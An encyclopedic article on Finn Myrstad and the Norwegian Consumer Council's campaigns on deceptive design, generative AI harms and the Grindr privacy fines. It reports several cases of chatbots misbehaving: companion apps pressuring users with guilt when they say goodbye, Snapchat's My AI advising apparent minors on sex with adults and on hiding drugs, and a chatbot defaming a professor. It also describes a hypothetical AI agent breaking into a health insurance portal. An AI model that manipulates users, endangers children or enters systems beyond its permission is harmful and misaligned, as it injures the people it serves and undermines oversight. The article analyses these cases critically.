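# Finn Myrstad and the Norwegian Consumer Council's case against generative AI harms

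## Finn Myrstad, the Norwegian Consumer Council and their investigations before generative AI

Finn Lützow-Holm Myrstad is a Norwegian consumer advocate and the director of digital policy at Forbrukerrådet, the Norwegian Consumer Council, a state-funded organisation that lobbies for consumers. His work covers privacy, digital security, the design of apps and websites and, more recently, artificial intelligence. In June 2023 the Council published *Ghost in the Machine*, a report arguing that generative AI (systems that produce text, images, sound or video from patterns learned in training data) already harms consumers. By then the Council had investigated talking dolls, children's watches, app contracts and privacy settings. Its method was to test ordinary products, publish the results, name the makers and complain to the relevant authorities.

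### A state body that lobbies the state

The decision to create the Council dates from 7 July 1953. Forbrukerrådet's annual report, *Årsrapport 2025* (2026), attributes it to the clear imbalance of power between consumers and suppliers. Newspapers feared lawsuits and would not name the products in the Council's tests, so in 1958 the Council started its own magazine and named them there.

The Council is legally an administrative body under the Ministry of Children and Families. The ministry appoints its board and sets its statutes, but the minister is not constitutionally responsible for its opinions. The ministry's funding letter for 2026, *Tildelingsbrev til Forbrukerrådet 2026* (Kvaal and Agneberg, 2026), allots the Council NOK 135.1 million. It sets no performance targets for the Council's advocacy, because the statutes let the Council choose and press its causes freely and independently.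 Parliament still votes on the Council's budget each year, and it cut the 2026 basic grant by NOK 1 million in a general round of savings.

The Council cannot fine anyone. That power lies with supervisory bodies such as the Consumer Authority (formerly the Consumer Ombudsman), which enforces consumer protection law, and Datatilsynet, the Norwegian Data Protection Authority. The Council also handled individual disputes between buyers and sellers until 2021, when that work and the last regional offices moved to the Consumer Authority. The Council then became an advocacy organisation, though it still advises people who call or write.

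The Council can also sue, which is a stronger tool than complaint, and its statutes direct it to do so in cases of principle. In a group action over funds that the bank DNB had sold as actively managed, an appeal court awarded 180,000 customers NOK 345 million. Norwegian supervisory authorities can fine a company or stop a practice, but according to the Council they cannot order the company to pay customers back. Such lawsuits are slow and expensive, though, and the Council has pursued most of its digital cases through complaints.

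Myrstad has been in the post since April 2013, according to the profile *Finn Lützow-Holm Myrstad*, and leads a team that researches, campaigns and litigates. In October 2026, *Webinar, 2 November* (Kaldestad, 2026), a notice on the Council's website, still listed Myrstad under the same title, and as chair of the Transatlantic Consumer Dialogue, a network of consumer groups. Before joining the Council, Myrstad worked in politics, energy and the private sector, according to OECD's *Finn Lützow-Holm Myrstad*, a speaker biography. From 2020 to 2022 Myrstad sat on the Norwegian Privacy Commission, a government-appointed expert group. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, later gave Myrstad its Rise25 award, which goes to 25 people "who are making the Internet and the world a better place", according to CPDP's *Lutzow-Holm Myrstad*, a biography from a European data protection conference.

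### Contracts that nobody reads

The Norwegian Consumer Council targeted app contracts early on. Privacy Conference 2018's *Finn Myrstad* credits Myrstad with leading the Council's work on the terms of digital services and with several successful complaints, including those against Apple's iCloud storage, the dating app Tinder and the running app Runkeeper. After the Council complained about Tinder, the Consumer Ombudsman took the matter up with the company. By July 2016, the Ombudsman was demanding terms that consumers could understand, according to The Nordic Page's *Consumer Ombudsman of Norway Puts Pressure on Tinder for User Rights* (2016).

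The same year, the Council dramatised the point with a live broadcast lasting more than a day, in which staff and helpers read aloud the terms of the apps on a typical Norwegian's phone. Myrstad used the reading in a 2018 TED talk on how technology companies get people to give up their data. He argued that people place unearned trust in connected products, and that tapping "I agree" cannot make up for this because nobody can read what they are agreeing to. If that is right, better-informed consumers will not solve the problem, and the duty has to fall on companies and the authorities that supervise them. The broadcast showed how long the contracts were, but judging their fairness required going through the clauses, as the complaints did.

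### A doll and four watches

Myrstad's other example in the talk was My Friend Cayla, a talking doll with a microphone and a loudspeaker. The doll connected by Bluetooth to a phone app, which sent the child's questions over the internet to be transcribed and answered. In 2016 the Council had the connection tested and found that a stranger within range could link a phone to the doll without entering a code or touching the toy, then listen to the child and speak through the doll. The Council also read the terms and found that recordings of children's voices went to Nuance, an American speech-recognition company, under terms that could allow other uses.

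The Council complained about the doll to the Consumer Ombudsman and Datatilsynet, while American groups complained to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer regulator. The strongest response came from Germany, where the Council has no standing. In 2017 the German telecommunications regulator banned the doll as a concealed listening device and told parents to destroy it. Several retailers stopped selling it.

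Later in 2017 the Council ran a similar investigation of watches that let parents track and call their children. The security company Mnemonic examined four models, the Gator 2, Tinitell, Viksfjord and Xplora. The results varied, but on the worst of them a stranger could take over the link between watch and app, follow the child's position and contact the child. Sellers said they had fixed the flaws or were fixing them, and one British chain withdrew a Gator watch. The German regulator banned children's watches with a listening function.

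These cases were comparatively easy to prove, because anybody with the same doll could test whether a stranger's phone connects to it. In its next large investigation, the Council examined whether the layout of a screen had pushed people into a choice they would not otherwise have made, which is harder to prove.

### Deceived by Design

When the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in May 2018, large companies showed their European users new privacy screens. The Norwegian Consumer Council's *Deceived by Design* (2018) is a study of three of them: Facebook's "Review your data settings" pop-up, Google's "A privacy reminder" pop-up and the settings pages behind it, and the privacy choices in a Windows 10 update. The investigators went through the screens using dummy accounts, took screenshots and compared the results with their own accounts.

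They were looking for what the Council then called dark patterns and now calls deceptive design. The idea builds on the nudge, an arrangement of choices that makes people more likely to choose one option without forbidding the others, as when a restaurant puts its healthier dishes at the top of the menu. A nudge becomes a dark pattern when it works against the user's interest and in favour of the business. The Council accepted that none of the techniques is wrong in itself, so its objection depends on whose interest a design serves. It grouped its findings under five headings.

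Most people never change a preselected setting. Google turned on personalised advertising by default but left location history and voice recordings off. Facebook's defaults were harder to see. Its face recognition screen was headed "Turn on face recognition if you want us to use this technology", but a user who just pressed "Accept and continue" turned the feature on.

*Effort.* Facebook and Google put acceptance behind one bright blue button and refusal behind a series of submenus.

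Facebook's wording presented face recognition as protection against strangers misusing users' photos and as help for people with impaired vision, without mentioning any drawbacks. Google warned users who switched off personalised advertising that their ads would be "less useful".

Facebook and Google used reward and punishment to influence users' choices. Users who did not want Facebook's new terms could follow a link to "see your options", but the only option was to delete their account. Google told users who declined personalised ads that they would lose the ability to block or mute some ads, but did not explain what muting meant.

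The screens appeared just as people were trying to use the service, and none of the three companies offered a clear way to decide later. On a phone, closing Facebook's pop-up brought up a false warning that users had to finish the review to continue.

Several of these worked together in Facebook's pop-up. A user in a hurry pressed "Get started" and came to a page about advertising based on data from other companies. Pressing the blue "Accept and continue" button allowed this advertising, and pressing the same button on the next page allowed face recognition. The user then pressed "I accept" to agree to the new terms, and a last click led back to the news feed.

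A user who wanted to refuse both uses began the same way, but on the advertising page had to click the grey button marked "Manage data settings". This led to an explanation and then to the choice itself, where the user selected "Don't allow", saved, and moved past a notice that Facebook had stored the choice. Face recognition required the same detour, this time past a warning that Facebook would be unable to help if a stranger used the person's photo to impersonate them. Each detour added four clicks. The quick route takes four clicks in the Council's text and five in its flowchart, apparently because the flowchart includes the final click back to the news feed. The careful route takes thirteen in both.

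| | Facebook | Google | Windows 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks on the quickest route | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Extra clicks to limit data use | 8 | 7 | 0 |
| Preselected in the company's favour | Partner-data ads, face recognition | Personalised ads | Nothing |

The click counts in the table come from the Norwegian Consumer Council's flowcharts. The Windows column matters most to the argument because it shows that privacy choices need not be tedious. Microsoft made "no" as quick as "yes" and told users that their device would work equally well whichever level of diagnostic data they sent. The design still nudged users slightly toward "yes" to tailored experiences, with a shining light bulb beside that option and a dim one beside "no". The Council acknowledged that Microsoft also had less at stake, since Windows depends far less on income from user data than Facebook and Google do.

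Facebook's heading read "You control whether we use data from partners to show you ads", but even users who refused had less control than this suggested. Refusing did not stop the collection of that data or advertising based on what they did on Facebook itself, and some companies that already had their contact details could still target them with ads. The Council cited research suggesting that people disclose more when they feel in control, in which case a weak control could do harm by encouraging them to share more.

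### The companies' answers and the missing experiment

The Council did not show the companies its findings before publication, reasoning that the screens illustrated a wider practice, so the companies responded through the press. According to Meyer (2018), in a Fortune article also headed *Deceived by Design*, Google said that it had given users "meaningful data transparency and straightforward controls" and kept improving them based on user tests. Facebook said that its approach complied with the law and followed the advice of privacy and design experts. In ITPro's *Google, Microsoft, and Facebook's GDPR settings 'dupe' users into sharing data*, Microsoft said it was committed to the GDPR across its cloud services, which the Council had not examined. None of the companies disputed a particular screen or click count in these replies.

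Myrstad told the press, "These companies manipulate us into sharing information about ourselves." The Council was more careful in its own text. It called the screen designs unethical, but on the law it only questioned whether consent obtained this way can count as informed and freely given, as the GDPR requires, and it said it was not offering a full legal analysis. Meyer reported that its letter to Datatilsynet kept to the same wording. Consumer groups in several other countries, including Britain and France, wrote to their own regulators on the same day, and BEUC's *How tech companies nudge users into choosing the less privacy friendly options* (2018) took the findings to the chair of the European Data Protection Board, which brings together Europe's data protection authorities.

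Examining screens can show that a default was on, that a warning was false or that one route was longer than another, but not how many people pressed the blue button because it was blue. Some users may not mind personalised advertising and would have accepted it on a neutral page. Separating them from the people the design steered requires showing different screens to comparable groups and counting how many in each group accept.

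The Council came closest to observing how users behave when it tested Google's promise that they could "easily delete specific items or entire topics". Two testers tried to delete an account's whole location history. Each gave up after going through 30 to 40 links, and they found the way only by searching the web for instructions. Five more people then tried. One found the right button without trouble, two found it after some going back and forth, one got lost and one gave up after more than twenty clicks. The Council concluded that most users would probably give up. Only three of the seven succeeded unaided, which shows that the task was not easy, but seven people are far too few to support a claim about most users.

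Later experiments supplied part of the missing evidence on how interface design affects people's choices. In *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (2021), the American legal scholars Jamie Luguri and Lior Strahilevitz offered a large sample of US adults a dubious data-protection plan, using screens that differed only in how much pressure they applied. Compared with a neutral screen, mild versions with a recommended "accept" button and extra steps to refuse more than doubled the share who signed up, and aggressive versions almost quadrupled it. In *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (2020), Midas Nouwens and colleagues ran a small field experiment on cookie notices and found that removing the refuse button from the first page increased consent.

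The Council was right that the techniques it described change what people choose, but that does not show how strongly Facebook's or Google's own screens influenced users in May 2018. The companies are best placed to know. Google once tried 41 shades of blue to see how users responded, and it cited user tests in its own defence, yet neither company's reply gave any results. As a consumer organisation, the Council could only ask for such data, which a regulator could demand.

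The Council's later report, *Enough deception!*, presented Norwegian consumers' own experiences alongside the examples of design. In 2021 the Council also published a report on Amazon's subscriptions and, together with other groups, complained to European and American authorities. Four years later Amazon settled with the US authorities for $2.5 billion, which the Council calls a direct consequence of that report. The timing is consistent with this claim, and the complaint may well have helped bring the practice to regulators' attention. But the American authorities had to build and settle the case themselves, and the Council's annual report gives no evidence that they would not have pursued Amazon without the Council's work.

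## The argument of Ghost in the Machine and its dispute with warnings of catastrophe

The Norwegian Consumer Council's *Ghost in the Machine* (2023) synthesizes other people's findings rather than relying on the Council's own product tests. The Council wrote it from February to May 2023, drawing on newspaper investigations, academic papers and company announcements published no later than 1 June. Staff tried the products, but their screenshots and generated images serve as illustrations. Outside contributors came from BEUC (the umbrella body for European consumer groups), the German consumer federation vzbv, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, the digital rights group Access Now and the University of Bergen.

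This let the Council cover many topics within months of ChatGPT's release, but it also repeated other people's errors and added some of its own. For instance, it wrote that ChatGPT used half a litre of water for a basic exchange with a user. The study behind that figure, *Making AI Less Thirsty* (Li and colleagues, 2023), estimated half a litre for about 20 to 50 questions and answers. The Council also repeated an old forecast that computing might soon need more electricity than the world generates. The International Energy Agency, in *Energy and AI* (2025), estimated that data centres used about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024. The Council's demand that companies publish their energy and water use does not depend on either claim.

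### From the data to the user

The Council counted five positions in the chain from training data to user. Somebody assembles the data. A developer trains a general model on it, and a downstream developer may adapt that model to a narrower purpose. A deployer then puts the model into a service, and the user types questions into it. One company can hold several of these positions, but they are often spread across organisations that know little about each other's work.

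Klarna, a Swedish payments and shopping company, announced in 2023 that it would use ChatGPT to recommend products. Suppose the recommendations favour certain shops and a customer complains to Klarna, the deployer. Klarna cannot explain the ranking unless OpenAI, the developer, tells it how the model works, and OpenAI may not see how Klarna uses the model. Each company can blame the other, and the customer cannot tell which of them caused the problem.

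Responsibility is even harder to trace with open models. LAION, a German non-profit, compiled a huge list of links to online images, some of which led to confidential medical information. Stability AI used the list to train the image generator Stable Diffusion and released the model for anyone to download. A person with a good graphics card can retrain it on a neighbour's face to make pornography, and Stability AI cannot stop them. A closed model avoids this problem but leaves one company in charge of access, prices and filters, which the Council also objects to. The Council asked for duties on both developers and deployers, without choosing between open and closed models.

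Public bodies face the same problem when they deploy AI. In his 2025 slides *Strukturelle KI-utfordringer for offentlig sektor* ("Structural AI challenges for the public sector"), Myrstad described the Council's own procedure for approving AI tools, which includes risk assessments and checks against internal principles. He concluded that many of these assessments cannot be made responsibly because the companies disclose so little.

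### The harms

The Norwegian Consumer Council put the power of large technology companies near the start of its list of harms. Microsoft, Google and Meta had the computing capacity to build large models and millions of existing customers to offer them to. In 2023, Microsoft required people to use its browser to access the Bing chatbot. When a search engine gives one generated answer instead of a page of links, people have less to choose from, and the search engine's owner can favour its own products. Secrecy makes such conduct hard to detect, and OpenAI had declined to open its training data and methods to outside review, citing competition and safety.

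Other harms come from what the models produce. They generate fluent falsehoods, and the Council expected the remaining errors to become harder to catch as models improved, because a reader who has had 99 good answers has little reason to check the hundredth. ChatGPT had falsely linked a real professor to a sexual harassment scandal, which is a privacy harm as well as a mistake. Image generators tended to show manual labourers when prompted for "African workers" and office staff when prompted for "European workers". A reporter got past his bank's voice check with a synthetic copy of his own voice.

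The Council also considered the workers whom the technology displaces or depends on. An American non-profit for people with eating disorders laid off its helpline workers as it brought in a chatbot, though a spokesperson denied that the chatbot directly replaced them. In Kenya, workers earned less than $2 an hour labelling descriptions of sexual violence so that OpenAI could make ChatGPT less toxic.

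The Council acknowledged that few of these problems began with generative AI. Social media had already made biased algorithms and traumatised moderators familiar. But anybody could now use generative AI, and companies were building it into services people already relied on.

### Replika, My AI and simulated emotion

A model trained on human conversation can generate text that reads as affectionate or hurt, and the Council's case on manipulation begins with the developers' choice of whether to allow it. People respond to such text even when they know that the program has no feelings. In the 1960s, users of ELIZA, a simple program by the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, credited it with emotions although they had been told it had none. A company can exploit this tendency to make customers feel guilty for staying away or to get them to pay.

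Replika, a companion app, was the main example. Its chatbot generated declarations of love and a show of sadness when a user rarely visited, and the company sold extras including new personalities, "selfies" and a virtual marriage. In February 2023 the Italian data protection authority found that Replika was collecting children's data without a legal basis. The company then cut back the app's features. Companions reportedly stopped "remembering" past conversations, and people who had treated theirs as a romantic partner were heartbroken. The Council took this as evidence that the bonds were genuine. The case is also awkward for the Council, which wants stricter enforcement, because a regulator's intervention set off the distress. Regulators would avoid causing such distress by acting before people become attached.

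Snapchat offered its chatbot, My AI, first to paying subscribers and within months to everyone, including the app's many underage users. The chatbot cheerfully advised a researcher posing as a 13-year-old girl about sex with a 31-year-old, and it told a journalist posing as a minor how to hide the smell of alcohol and marijuana. Those answers would have been just as dangerous in a neutral tone, so they show poor safeguards more than emotional manipulation. The Council also worries about manipulation, because a child may come to depend on an artificial friend, which the company can then use to advertise, collect data or charge for continued access.

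The Council concluded from such cases that content simulating human emotion is "inherently manipulative". It had been more careful in *Deceived by Design*, where it accepted that no technique was wrong in itself and asked whose interest a design served. Its recommendation is also milder than the claim. The Council wanted a ban on certain manipulative techniques, which might include significant restrictions on first-person language, emojis and simulated emotion, but it allowed these restrictions to depend on context and purpose, with a stricter standard for children and other vulnerable groups. If simulated emotion were inherently manipulative, context would make no difference. Asking whose interest a design serves is a better test, because it can distinguish a language tutor's "Well done!" from a companion chatbot's plea not to log off.

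Defenders of companion apps can reply that Replika was always presented as software, as the Council noted, and that adults may seek comfort where they like. They can also cite *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2025), in which Julian De Freitas and colleagues found that a conversation with a companion chatbot relieved loneliness about as much as one with another person, and more than watching YouTube videos. In another experiment, the relief recurred over a week.

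A week is short, however. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues had 981 people use ChatGPT for four weeks, randomly assigning them to text or one of two voices and to different kinds of conversation. People who used it more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. But participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have caused the heavier use. The study also tested ChatGPT, a general assistant, rather than a companion app.

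De Freitas and colleagues came closest to testing the Council's charge in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025). They examined 1,200 farewells across six popular companion apps, including Replika, and found that roughly four in ten drew a reply using guilt, fear of missing out or some other pressure to stay. One app, Flourish, never did this. In experiments with 3,300 American adults, such replies increased activity after the goodbye by up to 14 times, and curiosity and anger explained the effect better than enjoyment did.

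Telling users that they are talking to software does nothing about a reply like that, so the Council has the stronger argument on disclosure. Flourish shows, as Windows did in 2018, that a company can build the product without the pressure. But the findings support a rule against specific tactics, particularly when someone tries to leave or is asked to pay. They do not show that a chatbot harms people by writing "I" or using a smiling face, and a broad restriction on either could remove some of the comfort users get along with the pressure.

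### The distraction argument

The Council left artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can match humans across a broad range of intellectual tasks, out of its report because no such system existed and experts seriously disputed whether one ever could. Public debate was paying more attention to such systems in the spring of 2023. In March an open letter called for a pause in training the most powerful models, and in May leading researchers and company heads signed a statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

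The Norwegian Consumer Council claimed that warnings of catastrophe may draw attention away from current problems and so leave them poorly regulated. It also claimed that calling a hypothetical AGI an existential threat implies that discrimination, privacy and fairness are "inconsequential and marginal". This second claim is logically wrong, since a person can fear both AGI and current harms. The Council itself noted that the calls for a pause also raised accountability and safety.

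Companies can gain from how parliaments spend their limited time. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company was "scared" of the harm its systems might do, and the company gave safety as one reason for not letting outsiders examine them. OpenAI also called for regulation while threatening to leave the EU if the AI Act was too strict. Warnings of catastrophe can therefore make secrecy look like a precaution and make the companies look like the only people competent to advise on the danger. The journal Nature took a similar position in a June 2023 editorial, which told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday".

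*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) critiques this reasoning one premise at a time. The argument requires that talk of extinction cause something, such as hype and investment, and that this effect draw attention from present harms. The paper offers a simpler explanation for the first step, which is that ChatGPT set off the investment, which then led to more worry about extinction. But it grants that technology executives who resist regulation and promote self-regulation could be a distraction.

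Another objection is to the decision to set AGI aside at all. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the Nature editorial, relies on a basic rule of risk management that the worse an outcome would be, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Laws take years to write, so the fact that a technology does not exist yet is a weak reason to ignore it, and the Council wanted its proposed laws to be "future proof". Some catastrophes also do not require AGI. In its chapter on security and fraud, the Council mentioned in passing that models built for drug discovery could help design biological weapons.

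In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether warnings of extinction distract people, using three online experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Some read five headlines with short introductions about existential risk. Others read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that tone would not affect the result. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were and how much they would matter.

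Reading about existential risk raised people's belief that AI could cause it, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Concern about immediate harms did not consistently fall. The only sign that existential risk distracted people from immediate harms came in the second experiment, where the rated impact of those harms dropped by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, just short of statistical significance after correction for the number of tests. There was no such drop in the third experiment, which had 4,800 participants. It was not an exact repeat of the second, because half the participants in the second were British and all those in the third were American. In every group, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

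This is good evidence against the idea that a few frightening headlines push bias and job losses out of people's minds. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says only that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically occurring at the expense of" attention to present ones. But a participant can give every risk a high score, so the ratings don't show how a minister with limited time would choose between bills. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on human-like AI, likewise says the experiments leave open what happens to political agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

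Government actions in late 2023 provide mixed evidence. President Biden's October executive order on AI covered fraud, bias, privacy and job losses as well as the dangers of very powerful models. At the British AI Safety Summit days later, three of the four roundtables on risk were about catastrophic risks, and the organisers said that other forums were better placed to handle bias and misinformation. Settling the question would require comparing committee time, staff and budgets before and after the warnings, which is much harder than conducting a survey.

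Even campaigners who fear extinction have a practical reason to share the Council's emphasis. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and found that concern about AI rises when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health. They argue that campaigns focused on extinction have not produced lasting public engagement. If so, warnings of catastrophe may compete less for the public's attention than the Council feared.

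### Newer systems and a case that fits both concerns

The Council's technical description of generative AI is now more dated than its list of harms. The Council described generative models as "fundamentally designed to reproduce existing material", though potentially in novel ways, and compared their output to a "mash-up". It also said that the models could not think or reason as an AGI would.

That description was soon out of date. Google DeepMind reported in *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) that AlphaProof and a companion system had solved four of the six problems at that year's Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. A year later, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each announced a system that had solved five of the six problems in that year's contest. The problems are new every year, so there was no finished proof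 to copy. AlphaProof also wrote its proofs in a language that a computer can check, and the checker rejects proofs that only look right.

Much of the consumer case still holds despite this. Models still absorb biases from their training material, and a more capable companion chatbot can still be manipulative and may well be more persuasive. But the decision to treat highly capable general systems as too hypothetical to discuss is no longer justified.

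A hypothetical case shows how far the two sets of worries overlap. In it, an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own, breaks into the data portal of a public health insurance scheme. The agent does little direct damage, but its developer takes three months to tell the government.

For a consumer organisation, the sensitive data and the three-month silence are familiar. The new feature is that the insured people could be exposed to the breach without ever having used the developer's products, whereas the Council's chain ends with the user. For someone worried about catastrophe, an AI system entering a government computer system it should not have entered is a small example of the loss of control they fear. The minor effects are not evidence that a later failure would be disastrous. Still, a duty to report such incidents immediately would help address both concerns.

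*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) had already argued that the two concerns belong together, because the social and political harms of existing AI could make other existential risks worse. It proposed ways this could happen but did not estimate their likelihood. The connection in the insurance example is simpler, since the same failure of control that causes a modest harm now might cause a larger one in a more capable system.

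### Breaking Free

The Norwegian Consumer Council returned to generative AI in a chapter of *Breaking Free* (2026), its report on "enshittification". The writer Cory Doctorow coined the word for the deliberate worsening of digital services once customers can no longer easily leave. The Council now advised "a large dose of scepticism" towards promises of AGI. The chapter is mostly about money and does not discuss extinction or the distraction argument.

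The Council argued that companies push AI into existing products whether or not people want it. WhatsApp put its AI assistant behind the same button as search, so that people trigger it by accident and inflate the apparent number of users. Snapchat pinned My AI to the top of users' friend lists and for a long time made them pay to remove it. The 2023 report had raised Klarna as a concern for the future. The company had since claimed to replace 700 customer service agents with AI, then changed course as service got worse. Cheap generated material was also crowding out human work. The music service Deezer reported that more than 28% of the tracks uploaded to it were entirely AI-generated.

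The Council expected the same to happen to chatbots. Subscriptions bring in far less than the services cost to run, so providers will have to raise prices, sell advertising or put sponsored answers into conversations. Meta had announced that it would use data from its AI services to target ads, and OpenAI had announced that it would introduce advertising. In 2023 the main complaint about Replika was that the simulated partner manipulated its user, but by 2026 it was that a company can alter or withdraw something a person has come to depend on.

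The forecast about advertising rests on the companies' own announcements and is the strongest part of the chapter. The Council went further and called generative AI a bubble "ready to burst". No general collapse had occurred by early December 2026. Better models are not enough to refute the Council's financial argument, because a company can lose money on every subscriber even as its model becomes more capable.

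Myrstad presented the report to the public in the Norwegian Consumer Council's *Digital products and services are getting worse* (2026), arguing that power should move from the large platforms back to users, innovators and society. In *Ghost in the machine*, his slides for a Danish parliamentary committee in 2023–24, he urged members to learn from "our social media disaster" and asked whether they should believe the hype. Neither of these sources mentions catastrophic risk, and nor do the 2025 slides on the public sector, so the distraction argument can be credited only to the Council, not to Myrstad.

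## Personal data in advertising and in Meta's AI training

Under the GDPR, a company needs one of six legal grounds for anything it does with personal data. The Norwegian Consumer Council's disputes over advertising and AI training depend on two of them, consent and legitimate interest.

Consent is valid only if people give it freely, for a specific purpose, knowing what they are agreeing to, and by a clear act such as ticking an empty box. They must be able to withdraw it as easily as they gave it. The deceptive screens of 2018 had made it doubtful that users' consent met these conditions.

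Legitimate interest lets a company use personal data without asking for consent if it passes a three-step test. The company must have a lawful interest and say what it is. It must need the data for that purpose, with no less intrusive way of achieving it. Finally, people's rights and interests must not outweigh the company's, which depends partly on what those people could reasonably expect. A web shop that logs failed sign-ins to catch fraudsters should pass. If it sold its customers' purchase histories to a data broker, it would probably fail the third step, since few customers would expect that.

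People can object to a use based on legitimate interest, but only if they know about it. A company that needs consent can't use the data of someone who never replies to its notice, while a company that relies on legitimate interest uses it unless the person objects.

Data about health, religion, sexual orientation and a few other matters has stronger protection. The GDPR forbids companies from using it unless a special exception applies. For advertising, the relevant exception is explicit consent.

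### What ten apps sent out

In 2019 the Council picked ten popular Android apps, including dating apps, period trackers and a prayer app. It had Mnemonic, which had tested the children's watches, analyse the traffic leaving a test phone. Claesson and Bjørstad (2020), in *Out of Control*, logged more than 88,000 web requests and identified at least 135 advertising companies among the recipients.

All ten apps shared the phone's advertising ID, a code that lets companies recognise the same phone across apps, and nine also shared other data. The make-up app Perfect365 contacted 72 advertising companies. OkCupid passed on users' answers to personal questions, and the period tracker MyDays sent one company a full list of the apps on the phone.

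Grindr, a dating app for gay, bi, trans and queer people, used an intermediary called MoPub, which Twitter then owned. Several times a minute, the app requested an advertisement from MoPub and sent it the phone's exact location, the advertising ID and the user's age and gender. MoPub's reply specified another company to fetch the advertisement from, such as AppNexus, and which data to send there, and the app did so a few seconds later. Because MoPub chose the recipients as requests came in, nobody could learn from Grindr's privacy policy exactly who would receive the data.

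The table shows what Mnemonic saw the app send to the five advertising companies named in the Council's later complaints, and to Braze, a marketing company. All six companies also received the app's name.

| Company | Exact location | Age | Gender | Other data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoPub | Yes | Yes | Yes | Advertising ID |
| AppNexus (Xandr) | Not seen | Not seen | Not seen | Advertising ID, IP address |
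| OpenX | Yes | Not seen | Yes | Advertising ID, keywords including "Gay" and "Dating" |
| AdColony | Yes | Not seen | Yes | Advertising ID, Grindr user ID |
| Smaato | Yes | Yes | Yes | Advertising ID |
| Braze | Yes | Not seen | Not seen | Grindr user ID, relationship type, activity in the app |

AppNexus received the least data, but the app's name alone suggested that the phone's owner was not heterosexual. The regulator Datatilsynet and the courts later focused on that point.

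The counts are minimums. Mnemonic had to get around Grindr's security to see the traffic and may have missed some of it. It did not test iPhones, which had stricter privacy controls, and it could not see what the companies did with the data they received. This last gap matters more for claims that the data led to manipulation or discrimination than for the legal complaint, because sharing the data already requires a legal ground.

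### Six years of the Grindr case

The Council complained to Datatilsynet about Grindr and the five advertising companies on 14 January 2020. According to the Council's *New study* (2020), the privacy group noyb helped write the complaints, and more than 20 organisations in various countries asked their own authorities to investigate the industry.

Datatilsynet announced in January 2021 that it intended to fine Grindr NOK 100 million, then fined it NOK 65 million that December. Grindr replied that the decision concerned "historical consent practices from years ago", as Slater-Robins reported in *Grindr hit with major fine for sharing user data without consent*. The fine did cover only the period before Grindr introduced a new consent system in April 2020, but that change does not excuse the earlier sharing.

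The Privacy Appeals Board upheld Grindr's fine in September 2023, as did Oslo District Court in July 2024. The Borgarting Court of Appeal heard the case from 12 to 14 August 2025, according to PPC Land, and dismissed Grindr's appeal on 21 October. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Borgarting Court of Appeal upheld NOK 65 million fine against Grindr*, the court held that telling advertisers that somebody used Grindr disclosed data about sexual orientation. It found the users' consent invalid because Grindr had tied it to access to the app, and the company's seven-and-a-half-page privacy policy did not make clear how widely Grindr would share the data or who would get it. The Norwegian Consumer Council's *Grindr loses appeal* (2025) reported that the court also found it misleading for Grindr to say that it did not sell personal information to advertisers.

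Grindr paid in February 2026. In *Commitments and Contingencies*, part of its annual report to investors, it said it still disputed NOK 16.8 million in interest.

The complaint against AppNexus took even longer. By October 2026, when Datatilsynet fined it NOK 92 million, the company had become Xandr and Microsoft had bought it. Xandr argued that it had only followed Grindr's instructions and that Grindr was responsible for getting consent (Rijo, 2026, *Xandr deleted Grindr records mid-probe, Norway's NOK 92m decision shows*). Datatilsynet answered that Xandr had made its own decisions about the data and profited from it. It also found that Xandr had deleted records about its use of Grindr data while knowing it was under investigation.

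This decision may matter more than the fine against Grindr, because it applies to a company that most of the app's users had never heard of. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Norwegian DPA fines Xandr EUR 8 600 000 for unlawful processing* (2026), Datatilsynet held that every company sharing responsibility for the data must check for itself that the consent is valid and covers its own use. An advertising company can therefore no longer assume that the app has done this. Xandr had three weeks to appeal, according to Chen's *Norway fined a Microsoft subsidiary $9.6 million* (2026).

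As long as consumers cannot give meaningful consent, Myrstad said in Kaldestad (2026), in *Microsoft company fined 8,5 million euros following complaint*, "it is difficult to see how today's surveillance-based advertising system can be lawful". The decision is narrower, covering one app's consent screen between 2018 and 2020 and data sensitive enough to require explicit consent. But many other apps use the same kind of bidding system, and users who cannot find out who receives their data will struggle to give informed consent to any of them.

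### The campaign for a ban

The Council had asked for a broader remedy while the Grindr case was still at an early stage. Its *Time to ban surveillance-based advertising* (2021) argued that enforcement takes too long and usually comes after the damage is done. It also argued that data protection law covers only part of the problem, since profiling can help advertisers manipulate or discriminate against people, and the trade in data attracts fraud. The proposed ban would cover targeting based on tracking and profiling, whether a company bought the data or, like Facebook, collected it from its own users.

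Companies could still use contextual advertising, in which they pay to appear next to particular content, for instance by placing an offer of flights to England beside an article about English football. All readers can see the same advertisement, and nobody needs to know who they are. People could also tell their browser which subjects interest them.

BEUC's *Call to action against surveillance-based advertising* (2021), backed by more than 60 organisations and experts, asked the EU to consider banning such advertising in its Digital Services Act, then under negotiation. It also asked American legislators for a comprehensive privacy law. Fourteen companies added their support two weeks later, according to the Norwegian Consumer Council's *14 companies urge policymakers to ban surveillance advertising* (2021).

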